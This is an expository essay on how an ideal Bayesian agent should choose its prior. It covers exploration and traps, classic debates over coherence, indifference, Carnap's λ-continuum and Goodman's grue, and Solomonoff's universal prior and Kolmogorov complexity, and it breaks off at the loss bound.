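# Choosing the prior of an ideal rational agent, and the problems of the universal prior

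## What does a prior do for an ideal agent?

In Bayesian decision theory, an ideal rational agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis about how its world might work, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the actions with the highest expected payoff. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it has any evidence. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists disagree about how to choose one. The choice matters more for an agent that acts than for an observer who only predicts, because an agent's initial beliefs affect what it tries, and therefore what it can learn. The best-known candidate for an agent that knows nothing about its world is the universal prior, which gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and usually more to the simpler ones.

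### From prior to posterior

Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, works through a standard example. John wonders whether he has a disease that afflicts 2.5% of the population. He takes a blood test that errs 5% of the time, on the sick and the healthy alike, and the result is positive. His prior for the disease is 0.025. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence: 0.95 for a positive result if John is ill, 0.05 if he is not. The posterior is his probability for the disease once he has the result, and Bayes' rule gives it:

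posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ total probability of the evidence

A positive result had a total probability of 0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.975 = 0.0725. The posterior is therefore 0.02375 ÷ 0.0725, or about 33%. John probably does not have the disease, even though the test is fairly accurate, because so few people have it.

If a second patient has the same result but symptoms that justify a prior of 25%, the same arithmetic gives a posterior of 86%. The test is equally reliable for both patients, so their posteriors differ only because their priors do. Disputes usually follow this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out that people can often agree on the likelihoods, so their remaining disagreement comes from their priors. More evidence narrows the gap. If both patients test positive again on a second test whose errors are independent of the first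 test's, their posteriors rise to 90% and 99%.

So a poor prior is often harmless, provided that the evidence keeps coming. One clear exception is a hypothesis with prior zero, which stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. Bayes' rule also doesn't supply the prior that it updates.

### From belief to choice

To act, an agent also needs utilities, numbers that measure how much it wants each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. If the probability of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella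 has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the probability of rain is below 0.5, the walker should leave it.

The walker's belief about rain determines whether she takes an umbrella, but it doesn't affect what she learns, because she finds out whether it rained either way. In many other decisions, what an agent believes does affect what it learns.

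### The agent and its environment

Theorists model a long series of decisions as a cycle. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that serves as utility. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and network messages, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose rewards come from a human supervisor or a checking module. The model places the agent outside its environment. Leike concedes that this suits a chess program better than a real robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

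The *history* is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. An *environment* is a hypothesis about the world that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and any next action. Because these probabilities may depend on the whole history, one wrong action at the first step may change everything that follows, and the agent may never be able to start over.

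Rewards that go on for ever can add up to infinity, so the agent counts later rewards for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of a reward shrinks with each further step. The *value* of a policy in an environment is then

V = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The factor 1 − γ puts value on the same scale as a single reward, so that a steady 0.5 per step has value 0.5. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the total weight. With γ = 0.99 it takes 459 steps to reach the same share.

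An agent that knew its environment could simply look for the policy with the highest value in it. An agent that does not know has to average over its hypotheses, and the *mixture*, written ξ, is that average:

ξ = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + w₃ν₃ + …

Each ν is an environment, and each w is its prior probability. Given any sequence of actions, the mixture ξ gives the probability that the agent should assign to any sequence of observations and rewards. As the history grows, Bayes' rule updates the prior weights to posterior weights. A policy's value under ξ is the average of its values in the environments, weighted by their current probabilities.

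The ideal agent's rule of action is then short: *choose the policy with the highest value under the mixture*. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, write it as

π* = the policy π that maximises V(π, ξ)

The rule has no separate term for curiosity, but the agent still explores when exploring has the higher expected value. A policy can contain a plan such as "try this, and if it goes badly, go back", and the value of that plan already includes whatever the agent expects to gain from the result. Leike therefore warns against treating this agent as one that only exploits what it knows.

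### Which environments go into the mixture

A hypothesis missing from the mixture in effect has prior zero, so the list of hypotheses needs to be long enough to contain the true one. The usual choice is to include every environment that a computer could calculate, in the precise sense that comes from Alan Turing's work of 1936. *Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) describes a Turing machine as having a finite set of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares. At each step, the machine reads the symbol on one square, and a fixed table of instructions determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A function is computable if some Turing machine can work out its values, however much time and tape that takes. A universal Turing machine can compute whatever any other Turing machine computes, given a description of that machine, much as one laptop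 can run any program. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can.

Programs are finite strings of symbols, so one can list them all and give each a positive weight without the total exceeding one. Leike considers it a weak assumption that the true environment is on the list. Current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and he knows of no evidence that the physical universe is uncomputable.

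A pure predictor's prior more or less washes out when the true hypothesis is among those it considers, as the two patients' priors did. A forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever she predicted today, so she can correct her beliefs each day. An agent's actions can affect what it observes, so it may never see the evidence that would correct its prior. A case with only two hypotheses shows how this can happen.

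### Two levers

An agent pulls one of two levers at each step. It knows that the first always gives a reward of 0.5. It has never tried the second, and assigns prior probability p to the hypothesis that this lever always gives 1 and 1 − p to the hypothesis that it always gives 0.

Staying with the known lever for ever has value 0.5. Suppose instead that the agent tries the other lever once, keeps it if it pays, and returns to the known one if it does not. With probability p this yields 1 for ever, which has value 1. With probability 1 − p it yields 0 for one step and 0.5 from then on, which has value 0.5γ. The trial is worthwhile when

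p + (1 − p) × 0.5γ > 0.5, that is, when p > (1 − γ) ÷ (2 − γ)

The threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, at γ = 0.9 and about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A patient agent loses little from one bad pull and could gain for a very long time, so it will try the lever even when the chance of a gain is small.

For an agent with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05, trying the second lever has value 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4775, which is less than 0.5, so the agent pulls the known lever. The agent learns nothing about the second lever from that pull, so its belief stays at 0.05 and it makes the same choice at every later step. If the second lever is the good one, the agent forgoes half of the reward it could have had at every step. No observation will ever suggest that anything is wrong, because the known lever always gives the 0.5 the agent expects.

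Leike proves that if the prior gives the true environment any positive weight, a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability one. The theorem covers only the policy the agent follows. The agent gets no evidence about actions it doesn't take, so its beliefs about them can stay wrong indefinitely. Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the prior's bias "is retained indefinitely". They show how bad this can get by constructing dogmatic priors, which make an agent expect zero reward forever if it departs from one chosen policy.

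Research on bandits, which are sets of slot machines with unknown odds, had reached a similar result decades earlier. When payoffs are random, even an agent that tries the better machine may have a run of bad luck on it, give it up and never go back. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, quotes work that traces this "incomplete learning" to a 1974 paper by Rothschild. The survey adds that the result depends on discounting. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding optimal rule without discounting learns completely. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) has a more general theorem for decision makers who discount the future, which implies that any optimal rule eventually stops experimenting.

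The agent with p = 0.05 is rational, because it reasons correctly from its prior. If the untried lever were good in only one such world out of twenty, leaving it alone would be better on average, yielding 0.5 rather than 0.4775. If there is a fault, it is in the prior of 0.05, and the agent will never gather the evidence that could expose it.

### Exploration and traps

*Exploration* means taking an action partly to learn from it, not only for the reward the agent currently expects. In the example so far, exploring risks little, since a bad pull wastes only one step. Now suppose that if the second lever is bad, pulling it jams both levers permanently and every later reward is 0. Pulling it is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the agent should pull it only when p exceeds 0.5. A more patient agent is more willing to explore when it can undo its mistakes, but here the discount factor makes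 no difference, because the possible loss lasts as long as the possible gain.

The jammed levers are a *trap*, a state from which the agent can never recover the rewards it could once have had. Much research on learning agents assumes there are no traps. In a video game, as Leike notes, an agent that loses gets to play again. A robot that drives off a cliff may not get another chance, so an agent has to avoid some mistakes without a single example to learn from. Humans have reflexes and an upbringing to help them do this, but an ideal agent with no history has to get that help from its prior.

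Usually the agent will not know whether a bad pull is reversible. Let q be its probability that the second lever, if bad, also jams everything. The threshold for trying the lever then lies between the two earlier ones:

| If the untried lever is bad, the chance that pulling it is irreversible | Threshold for p at γ = 0.9 | Threshold for p at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
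| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As γ approaches 1, the threshold falls towards q ÷ (1 + q). Even a 10% probability of a trap keeps the threshold above 1/11, however patient the agent is. Like p, q is part of the prior, and the agent can find out whether a bad pull can be undone only by making one.

A prior can therefore fail an agent in two ways. It can lead to too little exploration, as with the agent at p = 0.05, which gets half the value it could have had. It can also lead to dangerous exploration. In the irreversible case, an agent with p = 0.6 pulls the lever, which is rational given its prior, and if the lever is bad, its value drops permanently from 0.5 to 0. The second failure is worse in one respect, because someone who knows about the levers could still correct the first agent, but no information can help the second, which already knows the lever is bad.

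The obvious ways to make the agent explore enough conflict with the obvious ways to keep it safe. A higher p makes it try good levers that it would otherwise have ignored, but also levers that ruin it. Forcing it to explore regardless of its prior brings the same danger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, in worlds that do not offer near-maximal reward forever, an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible value in every environment must keep trying everything, and ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which maximises expected reward under a universal prior, can fail in both ways. Ebtekar and Cohen note that it may stop exploring too early, and that whether it avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior.

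## Can rationality alone pick out the right prior?

The agent with a prior of 0.05 reasoned correctly, yet it ignored a good lever forever. If that prior was a mistake, some rule should forbid it. Philosophers call the search for such rules the problem of the priors, and they disagree about how many there are. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is coherent, meaning roughly that its probabilities are consistent with one another. Objective Bayesians also want a prior to be free of bias, so that an agent with no reason to favour one possibility over another gives them equal probability.

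### What coherence requires

Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and de Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937), treated a probability as a betting price. Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. She then considers 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for 1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so she loses 0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. By the Dutch book theorem, such a set can be made against anyone whose prices break the laws of probability. By a converse theorem, none can be made against someone whose prices obey those laws.

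The argument has known weak points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes that someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a cheap bet on something she firmly believes. Avoiding a sure loss of money also seems to be a practical reason for coherence, and one might want a reason that concerns truth. Some philosophers therefore appeal to accuracy instead, arguing that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out.

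In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage began instead with preferences between acts and laid down axioms for them, such as transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). He then proved a representation theorem, which states that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if it assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and maximised expected utility.

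Neither theorem rules out a prior of 0.05. The agent gives 0.05 to the good lever and 0.95 to the bad one, which add up to 1, as do 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.999 and 0.001. No bookmaker can exploit an agent with any of these priors, and all of these agents can satisfy Savage's axioms. De Finetti thought this was right. He took a prior to be somebody's actual belief, and in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951) he was willing to give up on a "rational uniquely defined criterion" for choosing it.

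The usual objection is that this permits almost any prior. For example, a prior that makes every sequence of coin tosses equally likely is coherent. But after a thousand heads in a row, it still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, because the two continuations were equally likely to begin with. An agent with this prior never learns from experience. Subjectivists such as Howson reply that deductive logic doesn't determine which premises people should start from either, and only requires those premises to be consistent. That seems right as an account of coherence, but it doesn't help someone choosing a prior for an agent with no opinions of its own.

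Many subjectivists accept one further rule, the Principal Principle, which requires an agent that knows the objective chance of an event to adopt that chance as its probability. Hawthorne and colleagues argued in 2015 that anyone who accepts this rule must also accept the objectivists' principle of indifference. The blog post *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) disputes the derivation. Wallmann and Williamson argue, on other grounds, that standard subjective Bayesianism cannot accommodate the Principal Principle and that objective Bayesianism can. If the derivation fails, the rule gives little guidance to an agent that knows no chances. It determines the probability of heads on the next toss given that the coin's chance of heads is 0.7, but not the probability that the chance is 0.7.

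### Indifference and the cube factory

Under the principle of indifference, an agent should give two possibilities equal probability if its evidence supports neither more than the other. If the agent knows only that a six-sided die is symmetrical, it should give each face a probability of 1/6. Subjectivists allow this assignment but, unlike objectivists, don't require it.

The principle of indifference can give conflicting answers when an agent can divide up the possibilities in more than one way. In a well-known example, adapted from one of van Fraassen's, a factory makes cubes with sides of between 0 and 1 metre, and the agent knows nothing else about it. If every side length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of less than half a metre is 1/2. But the cube's volume lies between 0 and 1 cubic metre, and a cube with a half-metre side has a volume of 1/8 cubic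 metre, so if every volume is equally likely, the probability is 1/8. Applying the principle to the area of a face gives 1/4. An agent that applied it to all three descriptions would therefore give the same event three different probabilities. A bookmaker could profit by buying from the agent, for 1/8, a ticket that pays 1 if the side is less than half a metre, and selling the same ticket back for 1/2.

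Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, says the difficulty is explaining what should count as similarity between propositions. White (2010) replies that the principle of indifference is sound and the paradox comes from applying it to mistaken judgements. He argues that evidence can't be neutral both between equal intervals of length and between equal intervals of volume, so at least one of those judgements must be wrong. This may save the principle, but the agent still has to find out which judgement to drop.

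De Finetti's more fundamental objection was that believing all values are equally probable is itself a definite opinion, as specific as any other. Not knowing the temperature is different from believing that it is zero degrees, and zero is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit.

Keynes raised another problem in 1921. One urn holds five white balls and five black, and a second holds ten white and black balls in an unknown mixture. Indifference gives a white draw a probability of 0.5 from either urn, although the agent knows far more about the first. Some Bayesians conclude that the right attitude to the second urn is a range of probabilities, perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1. But an agent that starts from every possible prior at once has trouble learning, because some of those priors will hardly change whatever it draws.

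### Invariance and maximum entropy

Jeffreys and Jaynes looked for a principled way to choose between length and volume. One of their arguments is that if an agent knows nothing about the scale of a length s, its prior should be the same whether it measures in centimetres or inches. Only a prior density proportional to 1/s stays the same under every change of unit. Under this prior, the probability that s lies between two values depends only on their ratio.

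Suppose the agent knows only that a square has a side of between 1 and 4 cm, and asks whether the side is shorter than 2 cm. A uniform prior over lengths gives 1/3 and a uniform prior over areas gives 1/5. With the 1/s prior,

probability that the side is under 2 cm = ln 2 ÷ ln 4 = 1/2

The area ranges from 1 to 16, so the probability that it is below 4 is ln 4 ÷ ln 16. This is also 1/2, so the two calculations no longer contradict each other.

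The problem comes back in another form in the cube factory, where the side can be any length up to 1 metre, however small. The weights 1/s then add up to infinity, so they cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution. Setting a smallest side fixes this, but the answer then depends on the minimum chosen. With a minimum of 1 centimetre, the probability of a side under half a metre is about 0.85. With a minimum of a thousandth of a millimetre, it is about 0.95.

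Jaynes's other proposal, maximum entropy, covers agents that know something but not enough to settle the probabilities. The entropy of a distribution is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy H of a distribution is zero if one outcome is certain and greatest if all the outcomes are equally likely. Jaynes proposed that the agent choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits what it knows. He argued that any other choice would assume information the agent doesn't have. One of his examples is a die whose throws average 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. Maximising H under that constraint makes each number more probable than the one before it by a constant factor, which the average fixes at about 1.45. The probabilities for one to six are 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35.

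Maximising entropy gives a definite answer once the agent has a list of outcomes and a constraint. Without a constraint, it assigns every outcome the same probability, which brings back the old problem of how to list the outcomes. For a die, listing the six faces gives a six a probability of 1/6, whereas listing "six" and "not six" gives it 1/2. For a continuous quantity such as the side length of a cube, someone must decide what counts as an even spread before the agent can maximise entropy.

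Statisticians have more refined rules for choosing a prior. Jeffreys's prior has a density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data change as the unknown quantity changes. This rule gives equivalent priors whether the statistician works with length, area or volume. For a coin with an unknown chance θ of heads, and a fixed number of tosses, the density is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). But if the plan is to keep tossing until the tenth head, the density is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)). Two statisticians who know equally little about the coin and see the same tosses can end up with different posteriors only because they had different rules for when to stop. Bernardo's reference priors (1979) maximise the information the statistician expects to get from the data. They agree with Jeffreys's prior in simple problems with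 one unknown, but in problems with several unknowns they depend on which one the statistician cares about most.

These recipes work well enough when somebody has already designed the experiment. But an ideal agent uses its prior to design its own experiments, so there is no fixed experiment from which to calculate the prior.

### Carnap's free parameter and Goodman's emeralds

Carnap sought the symmetry in language. Two sentences should have equal prior probability, he proposed, if one turns into the other when the names in it trade places. On this view it can't matter which emerald is the first and which the second, only how many of each colour there are. That requirement still leaves many priors. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap arranged a family of them along one parameter, λ. If there are k possible kinds of thing, and n observations so far have included nᵢ of kind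 i, then

probability that the next is of kind i = (nᵢ + λ/k) ÷ (n + λ)

The parameter works like a stock of λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds, that the agent brings with it. Suppose emeralds can only be green or blue, and every one so far has been green:

| λ | Probability that the next is green, after 10 green | After 100 green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
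| 20 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With λ = 0, an agent that has seen a single green emerald is certain that the next will be green. If λ is infinite, the agent has the prior under which a thousand heads don't change its prediction for the next toss. The sensible values are in between, but no symmetry determines which one to use, and Carnap left the choice open.

Goodman's objection, published in 1955, is that the formula's result depends on the words used to describe the data. An emerald is grue if it is either observed and green or unobserved and blue. It is bleen if it is either observed and blue or unobserved and green. All ten emeralds in the table are observed and green, so all ten are also grue. If an agent applies Carnap's formula with λ = 2 to the kinds grue and bleen, it gets a probability of 0.92 that the next emerald is grue. Nobody has observed that emerald yet, so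 if it is grue, it is blue. The same data and formula that gave 0.92 to green therefore also give 0.92 to blue.

It is tempting to say that "grue" is an artificial word because its definition mentions observation. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed and bleen if not, and would find our word the artificial one. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the same point about simplicity. Which hypothesis is simpler depends on which operations a language treats as basic, and the universal prior inherits this problem through its choice of universal machine. (Putnam had a separate objection to Carnap, that no computable method can learn every computable pattern.)

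These arguments count heavily against the ambitious form of objective Bayesianism, which holds that the same background information always fixes one prior. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan (2010) reject that claim as a dogma in *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism*. The arguments don't show that all priors are equally good, and hardly anyone would want an agent that expects blue emeralds.

### Do the differences wash out?

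Subjectivists have a good reply to the charge that anything goes. People can reasonably start with different opinions if shared evidence brings them together. De Finetti noted that, under mild restrictions, their conclusions move closer as experience grows. In the table, the agents with λ = 2 and λ = 20 are 0.25 apart after ten emeralds and about 0.07 apart after a hundred.

Blackwell and Dubins proved the standard theorem in 1962. Let P and Q be two agents' probability distributions over infinite sequences of data. P is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Q if Q gives positive probability to every event to which P does. If so, then with P-probability one,

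the largest difference between P(A | data so far) and Q(A | data so far), over all events A, tends to 0

This is a very strong form of agreement, because the events include claims about the whole infinite future. If the condition also holds with P and Q exchanged, both agents are certain that their opinions will merge. A Bayesian mixture meets the condition for each of its hypotheses, because it gives each one positive weight. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses this fact to prove that a mixture's predictions converge to the truth whenever the true hypothesis is on its list.

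Giving positive probability to every finite run of colours isn't enough to satisfy the condition. All three agents do this, but only those with λ = 2 and λ = 20 satisfy the condition with respect to each other. The agent with λ infinite is certain that exactly half of all emeralds will be green in the long run. The agent with λ = 2 gives this exact proportion probability zero, because it spreads its belief evenly over every proportion from 0 to 1. If all the emeralds are green, these two agents both start by giving the next one a probability of 0.5 of being green, but their predictions then move apart until they differ by almost 0.5.

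The theorem also establishes only what the agents themselves are certain of, and they could be wrong. Nor does it limit how long merging takes. An agent with λ = 10,000 will eventually merge with the others, but after a hundred green emeralds its probability that the next one is green is still only 0.505. For any amount of data, some coherent prior leaves the agent's probabilities almost unchanged.

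For an agent that acts, though, the theorem's main limitation is that it concerns only the data that actually arrive. If an observer with p = 0.5 watches the agent with p = 0.05 in the two-lever example, both see a reward of 0.5 at every step, as both predicted with certainty. Their forecasts of what they will see agree from the first step, but their beliefs about the second lever stay at 0.5 and 0.05, because watching the first lever provides no evidence about the second. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly define merging for two environments under a particular policy. Merging under the policy an agent follows doesn't imply merging under the policies it rejects.

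Some Bayesians use convergence as a rule for choosing priors. They accept a prior only if, wherever possible, its posterior would come to favour the true hypothesis as evidence accumulated. This approach began with Freedman's 1963 work in statistics. Carnap had already objected that a rule about the long run doesn't constrain what anyone believes now, and the usual answer is to combine it with other rules. An agent has the further problem that evidence may not accumulate unless it acts. If a bad pull does no lasting harm and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent's prior for the second lever must exceed 1/11, or it will never collect the evidence that could correct that prior. One could require priors to exceed this threshold, but the reason would be what the agent goes on to do, not coherence or ignorance.

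### Every learner assumes something

A simple count suggests that an agent can't avoid the problem by having no assumptions. Any sequence of 0s and 1s can continue in two ways, and a rule for guessing the next digit is right about one of them. Averaged over all sequences of a given length, every rule is therefore right exactly half of the time, whether it predicts that patterns will continue, predicts that they will break or guesses at random. Weighting all sequences equally amounts to adopting the prior with λ infinite, and an agent with that prior can't learn.

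Machine learning researchers say that there is no free lunch. Sterkenburg explains that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, with which it succeeds in some circumstances and fails in others. On what Sterkenburg calls the establishment view among Bayesians, an agent states those assumptions in its prior, and nobody can justify them absolutely. The exact theorems depend on what counts as success, and there are some free lunches if the standard is weak enough. The philosophical claim is also disputed. Sterkenburg cites de Canson, who in 2025 criticised both the history and the success of the idea that induction can be justified only relative to such assumptions. The counting argument itself is hard to dispute. If it is right, a prior's bias isn't in itself a defect, and the useful question is which bias suits the worlds the agent might be in. Even the assumption that the world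 is computable is a bias, though a much weaker one than most.

### Axioms for an agent that acts

The classical arguments mostly concern single bets on events that the bettor can't influence. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) extends them to agents whose actions change what happens. Sunehag and Hutter take the rewards as given and derive only the probabilities, whereas Savage derived probabilities and utilities together.

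They begin with contracts. A contract lists a reward, positive or negative, for each possible outcome, and the agent has to say whether it would accept or reject it. They call the agent rational if it meets four conditions:

1. It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. It accepts a contract exactly when it would reject the opposite contract, with all gains and losses reversed.
3. If it accepts two contracts, it also accepts their sum, and any positive multiple of either.
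4. It accepts any contract that can't lose, and doesn't accept one that is sure to lose.

These conditions imply that there are probabilities p₁, p₂, … such that the agent accepts every contract with positive expected reward and rejects every contract with negative expected reward. The proof treats each contract as a point in a space with one dimension per outcome. The conditions imply that the acceptable contracts fill exactly one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the tilt of the boundary gives the probabilities.

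The four conditions do not settle whether an agent should try the second lever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no danger of jamming anything, trying it is worth 0.5 more than staying put if the lever is good and 0.05 less if it is bad, so it is the contract (+0.5, −0.05). The agent with p = 0.05 rejects this contract because its expected value is 0.025 − 0.0475, which is negative. An agent with p = 0.5 accepts it because the expected value is 0.25 − 0.025, which is positive. Their boundaries have different tilts, but both agents satisfy the conditions, which allow any tilt that makes neither probability negative.

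A whole life of decisions works the same way, because the agent makes them all in a single choice of policy. Each policy is a contract that pays the policy's value in the true environment. The agent's probabilities for the environments are the weights of a mixture, and the rational agent picks the policy with the highest value under that mixture, as AIXI does. If there are infinitely many environments, the agent must meet one more condition, which is roughly that it judges an infinite contract the same way it judges long enough finite parts of it. Without this condition, the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive outcomes need not add up to the probability that one of them occurs, and proofs of merging require that they do.

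So the axioms yield a prior, expected value and, in the same paper, Bayes' rule, but they don't determine the prior's weights. Any non-negative weights with a finite total satisfy the axioms, and an agent may even give the true environment zero weight. Sunehag and Hutter have to add a separate requirement, which they call universality for a class, to make an agent take every environment in the class seriously. In their 2015 article, they call the arbitrary choice of prior an immediate problem for the Bayesian approach because it influences the result so much.

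The same article also loosens the second condition. An agent that rejects one side of a bet must still accept the other, but it may now accept both, because taking bets may be its only way to learn about the world. The resulting agent has a set of probability distributions and accepts a bet if its expected reward is positive under at least one of them. Such an agent explores more, but its designer now has to choose a set of priors instead of just one.

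*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) adds three principles to rationality to arrive at a particular prior. The agent must predict by choosing computer programs, must not change its mind about a program that the evidence hasn't contradicted, and must start out indifferent between programs of the same length. The last principle brings back the old difficulty that indifference depends on how the options are encoded. The paper's example is a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. An agent that first separates fruit from vegetables, and then apples from oranges, gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. An agent that gives each of the three its own symbol assigns them 1/3 each. For programs, the encoding depends on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs them. The four principles determine every weight in the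 prior once someone has chosen this machine, but they don't determine which machine to choose.

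## What is the universal prior, and what does it guarantee?

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published the prior that Sunehag and Hutter much later derived from their principles. He presented it as a general method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. The prior's weights depend on the lengths of programs.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

Comparing programs by length requires a fixed universal machine to run them. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x on that machine is

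K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts

A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print ones in a loop and needs only about 20 more bits to specify how many. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs of under 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Tossing a coin 1,000 times will therefore almost certainly produce a string with no such program. Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure of complexity independently in the 1960s.

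Hypotheses have a complexity too. Since one can list all programs, each hypothesis ν has a number on the list, and K(ν) is the complexity of that number. The universal prior gives ν the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights can't add up to more than 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another, which is a standard condition on the machine. To see why, imagine writing a program by tossing a coin. The chance of hitting a particular program of length n is 2^(−n), and under this condition one series of tosses can't hit two programs.

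### Two definitions of one prior

With these weights, the universal prior is a mixture like any other:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x) over all hypotheses ν

Here ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to a sequence beginning with x.

Solomonoff's own definition looks quite different. Feed the universal machine an endless series of fair coin tosses instead of a written program, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. The machine reads its input one bit at a time and can't erase what it has printed, so

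M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that make the output begin with x

where p includes only the input that the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x.

In this definition, the first few coin tosses select a program, and the rest supply any randomness the program needs. For example, a short program might copy the rest of the machine's input to its output. Since that input is random, the program amounts to the hypothesis that the sequence comes from a fair coin.

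Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2011 that the two definitions are equivalent. Leike connects them with Ockham's razor, which favours simple explanations, because short programs contribute most to the sum. He also connects them with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts, because every program that produces x contributes something.

### A toy case

Suppose only three hypotheses about a sequence of 0s and 1s matter. "All ones" has a 2-bit program, while "alternating" (1, 0, 1, 0 and so on) and "fair coin" each have a 3-bit program. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These add up to only 1/2, but Bayes' rule divides by the total, so the shortfall doesn't affect the predictions.

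Four ones then arrive. "All ones" predicted them with certainty and keeps its weight of 1/4. The second digit refuted "alternating". "Fair coin" gave four ones a probability of 1/16, so its weight falls to 1/8 × 1/16 = 1/128. The probability that the next digit is a one is therefore

(1/4 × 1 + 1/128 × 1/2) ÷ (1/4 + 1/128) = 65/66, or about 0.985

Carnap's formula with λ = 2 gives only 5/6, or about 0.83, on the same evidence, because it assigns probability zero to the exact law "always ones". In the toy case, that law started with positive weight and now has probability 32/33.

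### Programs that get stuck

Some programs print a few digits, then compute forever without printing another. Suppose we add to the toy case a 3-bit program that prints four ones and then gets stuck. After four ones, it fits the data perfectly and keeps its weight of 1/8. The mixture now gives a probability of 0.66 to a one, 0.01 to a zero, and 0.33 to no further digit.

A function that can lose probability in this way is a *semimeasure*. Its probabilities for "x then 0" and "x then 1" must add up to no more than the probability of x. No program can identify all the programs that get stuck, as the next section explains, so the universal prior includes them. It mixes all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, using increasing estimates.

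Sterkenburg explains that the wider class has the technical advantage of containing its own mixture, so the universal prior is one of the hypotheses it mixes. A mixture of only the computable probability distributions is not itself a computable probability distribution.

Some researchers interpret the missing 0.33 as the chance that the sequence, or the agent's life, is about to end. Sterkenburg objects that if the end of the world is a possible observation, one could encode it in the sequence like any other. He regards semimeasures as primarily "a formal necessity". Solomonoff rescaled the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, which restores 0.985 in this example. But the rescaled prior is harder to approximate. Sterkenburg asks why someone willing to accept an uncomputable predictor wouldn't just use the plain mixture of computable distributions, which never loses probability.

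### The loss bound

Forecasters often score a prediction by its *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability they gave to what happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. The probabilities of successive digits multiply, so their losses add, and the total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole of x.

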